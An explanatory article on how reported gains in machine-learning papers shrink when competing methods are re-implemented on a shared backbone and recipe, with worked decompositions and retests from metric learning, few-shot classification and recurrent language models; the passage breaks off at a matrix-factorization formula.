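# Re-implementing machine-learning methods on a shared backbone, and what happens to their reported gains

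## Why a published gain may not come from the published method

Much of the machine-learning literature consists of papers that propose a new way to build or train a model. Researchers run the new method on a public benchmark (a fixed collection of data with an agreed way of scoring) and report its score in a table with the scores of earlier methods, called baselines. The reported gain is the difference between the new score and a baseline's. Other researchers use these tables to decide what to build on, and engineers use them to decide what to deploy.

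A reported gain may arise because the new method uses a more modern backbone (the main network a method is built on) than the baseline does. The rest of the training recipe, such as the data, schedule, batch size and number of steps, may also differ. Researchers also tend to know their own method best and to spend the most effort on making it work well. To measure what the method itself contributes, somebody has to re-implement the competing methods, which means writing new code for them, put all the methods on the same backbone and train them with comparable care. The part of the reported gain that remains is the surviving gain. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) lists nine areas, including face detection and question answering, in which a re-evaluation published between 2014 and 2020 exposed faulty comparisons or faulty tests.

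The backbone depends on the kind of method. A new loss function changes the quantity that training minimizes, and its backbone is the network being trained, such as ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network from 2015. A module is an extra part inserted into a network, and its backbone is the surrounding network. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights, and its backbone is the whole model. An adapter is a small set of new weights attached to a large language model whose own weights stay frozen, and its backbone is that frozen model. In each case, researchers can swap the method and leave the rest unchanged, though this takes work.

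### How the comparison table comes about

The easiest way to fill the baseline rows of a results table is to copy the numbers from older papers. For *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) manually reviewed 769 machine translation papers published from 2010 to 2020. They found that copying was rare before 2015, but nearly 40% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 included comparisons with copied scores.

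A copied score reflects the backbone, data and training recipe used to produce it. In the same two years, 38.5% of the papers declared one method superior even though the compared systems used different data. Marie and colleagues regard this figure as a lower bound because they left out every doubtful case. To test how much a small difference in data can matter, they trained the same translation model twice on English and German sentence pairs, once dropping pairs with a sentence longer than 120 word pieces and once dropping those with a sentence longer than 60. The first version scored 30.9 BLEU (a measure of overlap with a human translation, on a scale to 100) and the second 26.6. This filtering step is so routine that papers rarely describe it, but it changed the score by 4.3 points, and most papers in the field would treat a lead of 1.1 points as good evidence for a better system.

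A comparison can also hide a difference in backbones. Mucsányi and colleagues reprint a table from *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning*, a paper that proposed a new loss for learning which images resemble each other. On the strictest measure, the new loss scored 72.7 and the best earlier method 69.5. The original table had no column for the network. Adding one shows that only the new loss used a ResNet-50, while all the other entries used GoogleNet or Inception-BN, which are older designs. Readers can't tell from the table how much of the 3.2-point gain came from the loss.

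Even when every row of a results table names the same backbone, the training recipes may differ. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) found that published accuracies for the unmodified ResNet-50 on the image benchmark ImageNet ranged from 75.2% to 79.5%. They brought the same network to 80.4% by changing only the recipe. The choice of which paper to copy the baseline from can therefore change a reported gain by more than four points, even if the new method stays the same.

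### Splitting the gain into three parts

Wightman and colleagues write accuracy as a function of the architecture, the training setting and measurement noise. A slightly different version of this makes the problem exact. Let S(m, b, r) be the score of method m on backbone b with recipe r. The old paper measured S(old, b1, r1), the new paper measured S(new, b2, r2), and the reported gain is the difference. Adding and subtracting two scores that lie in between splits it:

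- method part: S(new, b2, r2) − S(old, b2, r2)
- backbone part: S(old, b2, r2) − S(old, b1, r2)
- recipe part: S(old, b1, r2) − S(old, b1, r1)

The three parts always add up to the reported gain, because the in-between scores cancel. With invented numbers it looks like this:

| Method | Backbone | Recipe | Score (invented) | Step up from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | b1 | r1 | 70 | |
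| old | b1 | r2 | 72 | 2 (recipe) |
| old | b2 | r2 | 78 | 6 (backbone) |
| new | b2 | r2 | 79 | 1 (method) |

A paper that copies its baseline reports only the first and last rows, a gain of 9 points, of which the method contributes 1. The third row, the old method on the new backbone with the new recipe, matters most, and the purpose of a re-implementation is to measure it. Comparing that row with the last gives the method's contribution, whatever the second row may be. How the other 8 points divide between the backbone and the recipe depends partly on which is changed first. If the old method scores 75 on the new backbone with the old recipe (also an invented number), changing the backbone first attributes 5 points to the backbone and 3 to the recipe.

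This kind of misattribution has happened to well-known work. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes one case. Tan and Le presented the EfficientNet image networks as an advance in architecture in 2019, but two years later Bello and colleagues showed that the gains came largely from a better training procedure.

### The method part can change with the backbone

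The one-point gain in the example is for backbone b2 with recipe r2. On b1 with r1, the new method might score 74 against the old method's 70, a gain of 4, and both gains would be correct. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. An interaction can arise here because the method repairs a weakness that only one backbone has, or because it needs a setting that only one recipe includes.

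Dahl and colleagues compared two common optimizers, Nesterov and AdamW, on a Wide ResNet, a small-image classifier. On the standard network, Nesterov had the lower test error, 3.76% against AdamW's 4.07%. They then changed the stride (the step by which a filter moves across the image) in the last block of the network. Nesterov's error rose to 7.26%, while AdamW's rose only to 4.20%. The cause was instability early in training. When they raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps, Nesterov's error fell to 3.78%. Anyone who had run only the altered network, without that gradual increase, would have concluded that AdamW is a much better optimizer.

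The gain from a module also varies with the backbone. In *MultiAttenGastro* (2026), an attention module for classifying endoscopy images improved results by 1.28% on one backbone, 1.07% on a second and 0.26% on a third, averaged over five runs each, but had almost no effect on a fourth (−0.05%). In robotics, *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) reports that the image encoder SigLIP did best on both sets of tasks when the backbone was a small robot-control model, but DINOv2 overtook it on one of the two sets with a larger backbone.

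Training all competitors with a shared recipe, meaning one fixed set of training settings, can still favor one of them. Wightman and colleagues developed a strong 300-epoch recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a vision Transformer of about the same size. ResNet-50 led by 79.9% to 79.6% under the ResNet recipe, while DeiT-S led by 80.4% to 79.2% under the DeiT recipe. Either experiment alone looks like a fair, controlled comparison, but the two rank the networks in opposite order. With each network on its own recipe, DeiT-S leads by half a point. That is probably the most sensible of the three comparisons, but it required tuning a separate recipe for each network.

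### What unequal tuning does

Tuning means searching for good hyperparameters, the settings that researchers fix before training starts, such as the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights). Nobody knows the best values in advance, so researchers try several and divide the data into three sets. The model learns from the training set, and researchers compare settings on the validation set. They use the test set only after choosing the settings, so the final score comes from examples that influenced neither the training nor the choice. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers train many versions of each model, keep the one with the best validation score and report its score on the test set. Papers often omit the number of versions, even though it matters a good deal.

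Suppose the scores from different settings follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a single try stays below some score x with probability F(x), then all of n independent tries stay below it with probability F(x) to the power n. That probability shrinks as n grows, so the best score creeps upward. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives the expected distance between the highest and the lowest of n draws. The curve is symmetric, so half that distance is how far the best try should lie above the mean:

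| Tries | Expected best, in points above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If two methods are identical except in name, and one gets 50 tries while the other gets one, the first will seem better by 2.25 points on average. If the second gets five tries, the gap is still about 1.09 points. With 50 tries each, the expected gap is zero.

Real scores have a ceiling, so they do not follow a bell curve exactly. Dodge and colleagues avoid the assumption by replacing F with the observed distribution of validation scores. This gives the expected best score for every tuning budget (the number of settings a method may try) up to the number of settings tried. They compared two classifiers of film-review sentences, with 50 random settings each. Logistic regression, the simpler of the two, scored higher with budgets below 10 tries, and a convolutional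 network scored higher with larger budgets, so neither can be called better without stating the budget. A budget large enough for good scores may still be too small for a stable ranking. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a reinforcement-learning study, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 tries, but on continuous-control tasks the ranking of the algorithms still depended on the budget beyond that point.

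A method's tuned result depends on the range of settings searched as well as the number of tries. Dahl and colleagues gave AdamW two reasonable-looking search ranges, one inside the other, and simulated 20 tries from each. On a vision Transformer, the median error was 22.0% with the narrow range and 23.6% with the broad one, a difference of 1.6 points for the same optimizer.

Both the COSEAL research network's guidelines, *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tell researchers to tune the baseline as carefully as the new method, and the textbook also tells them to state the budget. But the people who propose a method also control the baselines, and as Dahl and colleagues point out, even someone acting in good faith can easily pick a schedule or search range that favours the new method. In graph learning, *A Living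 Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that 67.1% of the papers analysed contain at least one result well below a value already on record for the same method. This suggests that weak baselines are common, although some of the gaps may partly reflect differences in recipe, not just poor tuning.

### Good settings and lucky runs

Tuning the learning rate produces a better model, and that model will mostly keep its lead on new data. But crediting that lead to the method is a mistake, because tuning could have improved the baseline too.

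A published gain can also come from picking a lucky run. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with slightly different scores. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with 100 seeds and one recipe, and got a mean of 79.72% with a standard deviation of 0.10. The best run reached 79.98%, very close to the 79.97% expected for the best of 100 runs if scores follow a bell curve. On a second test set, which other researchers had collected later, the best seed was one that had scored only about average on the original images. Reporting the seed with the best test score therefore adds a gain from luck, most of which disappears on fresh data. The risk is greater on ImageNet because its test labels are not public. As Mucsányi and colleagues explain, researchers use its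 validation set as the test set, so they may select a model and evaluate it on the same images.

A difference between two methods means little if it is smaller than the spread among seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.10, two single runs of the same method will differ by 0.2 points or more about one time in six. The spread can be larger on smaller datasets. In *MultiAttenGastro*, a single seed had shown the attention module reducing performance on the third backbone, and the researchers had attributed this to a conflict between the module and a component already in the network. They withdrew that explanation after the module helped in four of five seeds.

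## Image recognition: metric learning and few-shot classification

In 2019 and 2020, researchers in two areas of image recognition, metric learning and few-shot classification, rebuilt their field's methods on common networks. In both areas, a network must handle classes of image that were absent from its training data. Simple older methods performed much closer to the newest ones in these retests than in the original papers. The retests also showed how much the ranking of methods can depend on the network they share.

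### Metric learning and its two oldest losses

Metric learning trains a network to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers treated as a point in space. Images of the same class should be close together and those of different classes far apart, so that a search engine can respond to a query image by returning its nearest neighbors. Researchers mostly test on three collections: CUB200 (11,788 bird photographs in 200 classes), Cars196 (16,185 car photographs in 196 classes) and Stanford Online Products, or SOP (120,053 product photographs in 22,634 classes). They train on half the classes and test on the other half. The usual score, Recall@1, is the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbor belongs to the same class.

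The two classic losses both date from 2006. The contrastive loss works on pairs of images:

L = [d_p − m_pos]₊ + [m_neg − d_n]₊

Here d_p is the distance between two images of the same class, d_n is the distance between two images of different classes, and [x]₊ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The loss is zero once same-class pairs are closer than m_pos and different-class pairs are farther apart than m_neg. Its weakness is that it applies the same two thresholds to every pair, although some classes vary much more than others.

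The triplet loss compares distances with each other instead. It takes an anchor image, a positive (another image of the anchor's class) and a negative (an image of a different class):

L = [d_ap − d_an + m]₊

The negative must be farther from the anchor than the positive by at least the margin m. With m = 0.1, a positive at distance 0.50 and a negative at 0.55 give a loss of 0.05, which drops to zero when the negative reaches 0.60. Most random triplets soon have zero loss and contribute nothing to training, so researchers developed mining rules to pick informative pairs or triplets. Later work added many variations on these two losses, and also classification losses, which compare each image with one or more learned vectors per class instead of with other images.

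### How new losses came to look so much better

By 2019, published scores in metric learning had been rising for years. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined how researchers had obtained them. The most obvious problem was that they had used different networks. Researchers in this field start from a network already trained to classify ImageNet, and these networks perform differently before any metric learning. On CUB200, GoogleNet began with a Recall@1 of 41.1%, ResNet50 with 48.7% and BN-Inception with 51.1%, so a new loss tested on BN-Inception started ten points ahead of an old loss tested on GoogleNet. These starting scores also depend on the setup. When *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (Roth, Milbich and colleagues, 2020) measured the same three networks with an untrained final layer, ResNet50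 came last, at 43.8%.

Other differences appeared only in the code. Most papers described a simple way of cropping the training images, but Musgrave and colleagues found that the official code for some recent papers used a more elaborate method, which varies the size and shape of each crop and helps reduce overfitting. They also found that the code for a 2019 paper froze, during training, the batch-normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. According to a comment in the code, this improved results by 2 points on CUB200, but the paper did not mention it.

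The old losses were also poorly implemented. Some of the low scores that papers cited for them seem to come from a 2016 paper, whose code for the contrastive and triplet losses used only N/2 pairs or N/3 triplets from a batch of N images. A batch of 32 images, four from each of eight classes, contains 496 pairs and 2,688 triplets, but this code would use only 16 pairs or 10 triplets. It also set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later papers cited the low scores without reimplementing the losses, so many could report relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss.

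Most researchers chose their models on the test set. They trained on the first half of the classes and tested on the second half, without a validation set. They measured test accuracy at regular intervals during training and reported the highest value. Some instead reported accuracy after a fixed number of steps, without explaining how they chose that number, and still tuned hyperparameters on test scores. Picking the best of many test scores inflates the reported accuracy, and the effect is larger for a loss whose accuracy fluctuates more between checks.

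### Three retests, 2019–2020

Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju (2019), in *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms*, re-implemented 12 methods and ran a hyperparameter grid search for each. They used one batch size throughout and 64-dimensional embeddings for most methods. Eleven of the methods had published scores on Cars196, ranging from 49.2% to 84.2%. On a shared BN-Inception backbone, the same eleven ranged from 60.9% to 77.0%, so the spread shrank from 35 points to 16. The order also changed. Structured clustering, a 2017 method, rose from eighth place to third as its score went from the published 58.1% to 73.3%. Some of the shrinkage comes from the small embeddings, which held back methods designed for larger ones. Ranked list loss, for example, did far worse with 64 dimensions than with its original 512.

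They then ran the methods on CUB200 with a ResNet in place of Inception-BN and left the other settings alone. Three methods lost accuracy, but margin loss improved from 51.3% to 59.6%, moving from eighth to second among the eleven methods with results on both networks. Margin loss comes from *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning*, whose results table compared a ResNet-50 with older networks. Its original lead may therefore have come from both a better network and a loss that happens to suit that network.

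Roth and colleagues compared 14 losses and four mining rules on a shared ResNet50 backbone with embeddings of 128 numbers. They fixed the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the training data), searched a small grid for each loss around the values its inventors had proposed, and averaged five runs. On CUB200 most losses scored between 60% and 63%, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 across runs. The mining rule often mattered more than the loss. On Cars196 the triplet loss scored 70.6% with random triplets, 72.5% with semihard mining (negatives that are close to the anchor but still farther away than the positive) and 79.1% when the choice of negatives took their distances into account. ArcFace, a much newer loss, scored 79.2%. Fehérvári and colleagues had earlier tested the triplet loss with semihard mining, found it the worst method on retrieval and called further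 comparisons with it unnecessary. Judging by the later study, its poor performance was probably due more to the mining rule than to the loss.

A matched comparison can also confirm a gain. Roth and colleagues proposed a small change that occasionally swaps a negative for a positive to keep the network from clustering each class too tightly. With the same network and recipe, it raised the score of one version of margin loss from 77.7% to 82.4% on Cars196, but added only 0.2 points on SOP.

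Musgrave and colleagues ran the strictest of the three retests, published in 2020. They put 13 losses, and one combination of a loss with a mining rule, on a BN-Inception network with frozen batch normalization, embeddings of 128 numbers and batches of 32 images. The procedure for each loss and dataset was as follows:

1. Set aside the second half of the classes as the test set, and divide the first half into four groups. On CUB200 each group has 25 classes.
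2. Pick a set of hyperparameters for the loss. Train four models, each on three of the groups, and measure each model's accuracy on the group it did not see.
3. Average the four accuracies and let Bayesian optimization, a search that uses earlier results to choose the next try, propose new hyperparameters. Do this 50 times, which takes 200 training runs.
4. Train again ten times with the best hyperparameters found, and only then measure accuracy on the test classes.

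The validation classes, like the test classes, are new to the model, so the search favors settings that generalize to unfamiliar classes. The table shows the single models' average Recall@1 in percent. "Pretrained" is the network before any metric learning.

| Loss | Year | CUB200 | Cars196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | | 50.54 | 43.27 | 47.25 |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 59.73 | 69.80 | 69.34 |
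| Triplet | 2006 | 55.76 | 65.68 | 67.33 |
| NT-Xent | 2016 | 58.12 | 68.16 | 69.88 |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 57.88 | 73.46 | 71.30 |
| Margin | 2017 | 54.78 | 68.24 | 65.78 |
| Margin, one threshold per class | 2017 | 55.56 | 67.54 | 67.56 |
| Normalized softmax | 2017 | 58.75 | 72.55 | 71.65 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 59.63 | 74.67 | 70.71 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 60.17 | 72.10 | 70.88 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 55.58 | 65.08 | 68.13 |
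| SNR | 2019 | 58.06 | 69.69 | 69.45 |
| Multi-similarity | 2019 | 57.60 | 73.77 | 70.43 |
| Multi-similarity with mining | 2019 | 59.41 | 71.80 | 71.25 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 59.94 | 73.69 | 70.88 |

On CUB200 the contrastive loss, then 14 years old, scored within half a point of the best loss and ahead of most losses from 2016 to 2019. Musgrave and colleagues call the trend over the years a relatively flat line. That is a fair judgment of the published claims, but some losses do perform better than others. CosFace beats the contrastive loss by 4.9 points on Cars196, where the 95% confidence intervals extend only a few tenths of a point either way, and the best loss on SOP beats it by 2.3 points. Some of the most useful progress was therefore available from face recognition, where CosFace and ArcFace originated. Metric-learning papers had consistently left such losses out of their comparisons,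 although nothing in them is specific to faces.

### Objections to the retests

Musgrave and colleagues criticized the two earlier retests for not dealing with selection on the test set. They also criticized Roth and colleagues for searching only near the original hyperparameters. Roth and colleagues describe their searches as cross-validation, so the test-set criticism applies less clearly to them. They point to a different problem with their setup. Losses that perform differently with 128-dimensional embeddings seem to perform similarly with 512 dimensions, so the usual choice of 128 for ResNet50 puts some losses at a disadvantage.

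The strictest retest has similar weaknesses. It tuned the hyperparameters of each loss but used the same network learning rate for all of them. Its batches of 32 images hurt FastAP, which caught up with the other losses on CUB200 when Musgrave and colleagues repeated the experiment with batches of 256. Margin loss comes last on CUB200 and SOP in the table above, but Roth and colleagues found it to be one of the two best losses on average. The two studies used different backbones and different sampling. Roth and colleagues used margin loss with its original rule for choosing negatives by distance, whereas Musgrave and colleagues combined only multi-similarity loss with a mining rule. This leaves open whether margin loss without its sampling rule is a faithful re-implementation of the method.

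### Metric learning on modern backbones

Berton, Musgrave and Masone (2025), in *All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models*, criticize earlier benchmarks, including Musgrave's own from five years before, for comparing losses without examining how the parts of the pipeline affect one another. They switched to DINO-v2, a Transformer trained on unlabeled images, and tested 34 losses, searching over learning rates for each. They used the best 12 in the main experiments, which covered four datasets with three seeds per setting.

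Berton and colleagues found that results on CUB200 and Cars196 are noisy and hardly depend on the choice of loss. Replacing up to 32% of the training labels with random ones made little difference on either dataset. On CUB200, the network performed about as well before metric learning as after it. Even a careful comparison on such a benchmark can no longer distinguish good losses from bad ones.

The two larger datasets still showed differences, but these depended on the batch size. Classification losses worked well with small batches, while losses that compare images with each other overtook them at around 256 to 512 images per batch. At a batch size of 256, classification losses did best on iNaturalist, a large collection of species photographs, and comparison losses did best on SOP. A shared recipe would thus favor classification losses with batches of 32 and comparison losses with batches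 of 512. A shared learning rate could also skew the results. Classification losses add their own weights, and the best learning rate for these was about 1, a million times the best rate for the network. Using the network's rate for both often lowered a stricter retrieval score by more than 10 points.

*FDSML* (2026) includes a test that kept the network (ResNet-50) and the loss (Proxy-Anchor) fixed and varied only the pretraining. Recall@1 on Cars196 was 40.9% from random starting weights and 87.7% from ImageNet weights. That difference of nearly 47 points is about five times the gap between the best and worst losses for Cars196 in the table above. The loss can still matter for particular uses. In *Variance & Greediness* (2026), Zeng, Niu and colleagues compared seven losses on five datasets and report that the triplet loss and SCL retrieve the right first result more often when classes differ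 only in fine detail. They attribute this to both losses preserving variation within a class.

### Few-shot classification and the depth of the backbone

Few-shot classification is the task of learning new classes from a handful of labeled images. In a 5-way 1-shot test, the model gets one labeled image from each of five new classes and has to sort other images into those classes. Each test is called an episode, and researchers average accuracy over hundreds of them. The standard dataset, mini-ImageNet, has 100 classes of 600 images each, with 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing.

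Most few-shot methods of the late 2010s used meta-learning, training the model on many small practice episodes. ProtoNet averages the embeddings of each class's labeled images and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. MatchingNet compares the new image with every labeled image, and RelationNet replaces the fixed distance with a small network trained to compare them. MAML finds starting weights that can be adapted to a new task in a few training steps. A much simpler alternative is to train an ordinary classifier on the training classes, freeze the network and fit a new final layer to the few labeled images from the new classes.

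Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, put all of these methods on the same backbones. They called the simple alternative Baseline, and added Baseline++, which scores an image by the angle between its features and a learned vector for each class. They first checked their code against published scores, and none of their meta-learning re-implementations scored more than 2 points lower. Earlier work had understated the accuracy of the simple baseline. Its published 5-shot accuracy on mini-ImageNet was 51.0%, from training without data augmentation (random crops, flips and color changes). Their own version scored 54.5% without augmentation and 62.5% with it, close to MAML's 62.7%.

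They then varied the backbone's depth, from Conv-4, a four-layer convolutional network that was standard in the field, to a 34-layer ResNet. The table gives 5-shot accuracy in percent for two of the five networks.

| Method | mini-ImageNet, Conv-4 | mini-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | CUB200, Conv-4 | CUB200, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.53 | 74.27 | 64.16 | 82.85 |
| Baseline++ | 66.43 | 75.68 | 79.34 | 83.58 |
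| MatchingNet | 63.48 | 68.88 | 75.29 | 84.45 |
| ProtoNet | 64.24 | 73.68 | 76.39 | 86.64 |
| MAML | 62.71 | 65.72 | 75.75 | 83.47 |
| RelationNet | 66.60 | 69.83 | 77.84 | 84.05 |

On CUB200, the deeper network shrinks the gap between the best and worst methods from 15.2 points to 3.8. Chen and colleagues attribute this to variation within each class. Several of the methods pull images of the same class closer together, but a deeper network already does much of this, so the methods have less variation left to reduce.

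On mini-ImageNet the gap grows instead, from 4.1 points to 10.0, and the order changes. Baseline rises from last of the six methods with Conv-4 to second with ResNet-18, while RelationNet falls from first to fourth. Baseline gains 11.7 points with the deeper network and MAML only 3.0. With ResNet-18, Baseline's lead over ProtoNet is within the margin of error, but its lead over the other three meta-learning methods is not. How well the simple method compares thus depends on the choice of shared backbone. However, image size also increased with depth, from 84 to 224 pixels on a side, so depth may not explain all of the change.

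The shared training setting also affected the methods' ranking. ProtoNet was originally trained on 20-class episodes for the 5-shot test, but Chen and colleagues used five classes for every method. With 20 classes, their ProtoNet scored 66.7% on Conv-4 instead of 64.2%, which would have placed it level with RelationNet at the top of the first column.

The reversal on mini-ImageNet may be due to how much the test classes differ from the training classes. The bird classes in CUB200 resemble one another more than the classes in mini-ImageNet do. To test a larger shift, Chen and colleagues trained on mini-ImageNet and tested on CUB200, using ResNet-18. Baseline was the most accurate at 65.6%, followed by Baseline++ and ProtoNet at 62.0% each, and MAML was last at 51.3%. Baseline fits a new classifier to the new classes, whereas the meta-learning methods had adapted to them little or not at all.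 MatchingNet and MAML both improved considerably when the researchers trained them further on the labeled images.

Because rankings depend on depth, anyone who proposes a method can influence how it compares with others by choosing the backbone. *Regression Networks for Meta-Learning Few-Shot Classification* (2019) also reports that the ranking of distance-based methods shifts significantly between Conv-4 and deeper ResNets, which results at a single depth would not have shown. Its new method generally performs best with ResNet-10 and deeper backbones. With Conv-4, it beats all the others on both datasets when there are ten labeled images per class.

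### Plain fine-tuning

Chen's Baseline keeps the network frozen. In *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019) instead fine-tuned the whole network, continuing to train all of its weights on the few labeled images. They used WRN-28-10, a wide 28-layer network, with the same hyperparameters on all the standard benchmarks.

Their main results table mixes backbones, since most of the competing scores come from papers that used smaller networks. The fairest comparison is with LEO, a meta-learning method that also ran on WRN-28-10 and whose inventors had tuned it separately for different test formats. On mini-ImageNet, plain fine-tuning scored 79.9% against LEO's 77.6% with five labeled images per class, but 59.6% against 61.8% with one. Plain fine-tuning is therefore a strong baseline with a few images per class, but a weaker one with a single image.

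Dhillon and colleagues closed that gap with transductive fine-tuning, which minimizes the usual loss on the labeled images plus the entropy of the model's predictions on the unlabeled test images. Minimizing entropy pushes the model towards confident predictions. Accuracy with one labeled image rose to 68.1%. Every episode includes 15 unlabeled images per class, so this method has more information than one that handles each test image separately. With only one unlabeled image per class, it still reached 66.9%. It takes about 21 seconds per episode, compared with 0.07 seconds for ProtoNet.

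The size of this gain also depended on the backbone's earlier training. Dhillon and colleagues trained the same network on 7,491 classes from a much larger version of ImageNet and tested it on new classes from that collection. In the 5-way 1-shot test, just setting the final layer from the labeled images gave 87.2% accuracy, and transductive fine-tuning gave 89.0%, a difference within the margin of error. On mini-ImageNet, fine-tuning had added nearly ten points.

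### Few-shot learning in 2026

Few-shot researchers now mostly start from large pretrained models. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of adapting such models on ten datasets. They found that the choice of pretrained model matters most. In paired tests across 6,000 tasks, many sophisticated methods had a negligible advantage over fine-tuning all the weights.

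Few-shot scores vary widely between tasks, so comparing methods reliably requires many of them. For a small DINOv2 model adapted to satellite images with one labeled image per class, the 95% confidence interval for a single task ran from below 50% to above 80%, depending on which images were labeled. Earlier papers often averaged only about three tasks, and with so few, the choice of seed can determine how the methods rank.

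Luo and colleagues also describe a problem related to test-set selection. Many researchers tune a few-shot method on a large labeled validation set from the target dataset, which someone with only a few labeled images would not have. The tuning matters because the best learning rate for the backbone varied 25-fold among ten tasks from the same dataset. Luo and colleagues propose running each method with a range of settings and combining the predictions, so that nobody has to choose a single setting. In one test, nine individual settings scored between 42.5% and 71.0%, and the combination scored 70.7%. With this procedure, a method that works only with exactly the right settings loses some of its advantage.

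*Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, November 2026) applies the shared-backbone test to models that connect images with text. The best known of these, CLIP, can classify a picture without any labeled images by comparing it with the names of the classes. Dozens of methods use a few labeled images to correct CLIP's answers. The paper tests a simpler method, a logistic regression on the image network's frozen features that counts each class name as an additional training example. The comparison covers 11 datasets and published results from 74 papers.

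On CLIP's features, the simple classifier scored 71.1% with one image per class and 81.4% with 16. More elaborate methods had the best published results on CLIP, 76.1% and 86.8%, about five points higher. On the features of PE-Core-L, a newer and stronger model, the simple classifier scored 87.1% and 91.4%. Most of that improvement came from the features, since PE-Core-L reaches 83.8% without any labeled images. But when Bensaid and colleagues re-implemented earlier methods on PE-Core-L's features, all of them scored below the simple classifier at every number of images, except a closely related method that nearly tied with it. They argue that the elaborate methods had been compensating for weaknesses in CLIP's image features. Tuning may explain part of the reversal, because many of the published CLIP results came from methods tuned separately for each dataset, while the re-implemented methods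 had to use one configuration for all of them.

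## Recurrent language models and recommender systems: older methods tuned again

The best-known retests in language modelling and recommender systems date from 2017 to 2020 and focused mainly on the old baselines, whereas the image-recognition retests rebuilt a whole field's methods on one network. In several cases, carefully tuning a baseline was enough to remove the improvement that later papers had claimed over it.

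### LSTMs and their intended successors

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. Before Transformers took over, most language models were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry a summary of the earlier words forward. The standard one was the LSTM (long short-term memory), from 1997. At each step t it updates a memory c:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ j_t

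Here j_t is new content computed from the current word and the previous state, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The gates f_t and i_t hold values between 0 and 1. When f_t is near 1 and i_t is near 0, the network keeps an old memory almost unchanged, so it can use words from much earlier in the text.

By 2017 several newer designs had better published results. The Recurrent Highway Network (RHN) passes its state through several layers for every word. The NAS cell came from an automated search through thousands of candidate designs. The usual measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives the correct word. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

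Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared the three designs with the same number of weights, either 10 or 24 million. They tuned the models with Google Vizier, which uses Bayesian optimization, the method Musgrave and colleagues later used for metric learning. They tuned six or seven hyperparameters per model, including the learning rate, the share of weights spent on word embeddings and several rates of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training to limit overfitting). Tuning one LSTM took about 1,500 training runs, whereas a grid search with five values for each of six hyperparameters would have taken 15,625.

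The table gives test perplexities. The retuned models have 24 million weights and the published ones between 22 and 28 million.

| Model | Penn Treebank, published | Penn Treebank, retuned | WikiText-2, published | WikiText-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 87.7 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | | 69.8 |

On Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, the RHN's published perplexity was 3.6 points better than the LSTM's, but after retuning it was 3.9 points worse. All three models improved, the LSTM by 10.7 points and the RHN and NAS by only 3 to 4. Melis and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the RHN's inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly than anyone had tuned the LSTM. Changing only the seed moved perplexity by about 0.4, and they treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable, so the LSTM's lead of 1.4 over NAS is real but small.

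Earlier researchers had often trained models on WikiText-2 with settings chosen for Penn Treebank. A one-layer LSTM with those settings scored 76.3, and the same model tuned on WikiText-2 itself scored 65.9. This difference of more than ten points is about as large as the gap between the retuned LSTM and the retuned RHN.

The comparison was still slightly uneven. On these two datasets, Melis and colleagues tested the LSTM at three depths and the other designs at one each, and they gave the RHN five layers although its inventors had used ten. On a third dataset, which tests character prediction, the LSTM and the RHN were nearly tied. Neither matched the RHN's best published score, but Melis and colleagues had trained for only about a tenth as long as the RHN's inventors. They conclude that the three designs are closely matched, which fits the evidence better than ranking the LSTM first.

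### Matrix factorization on MovieLens 10M

A recommender system predicts what a person will like from what that person and others have chosen or rated before. The data form a large table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and most of its cells are empty. Matrix factorization fills them by giving each user u a list of d numbers, p_u, and each item i another such list, q_i. The predicted rating is

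b + b_u + b_i + p_u · q_i

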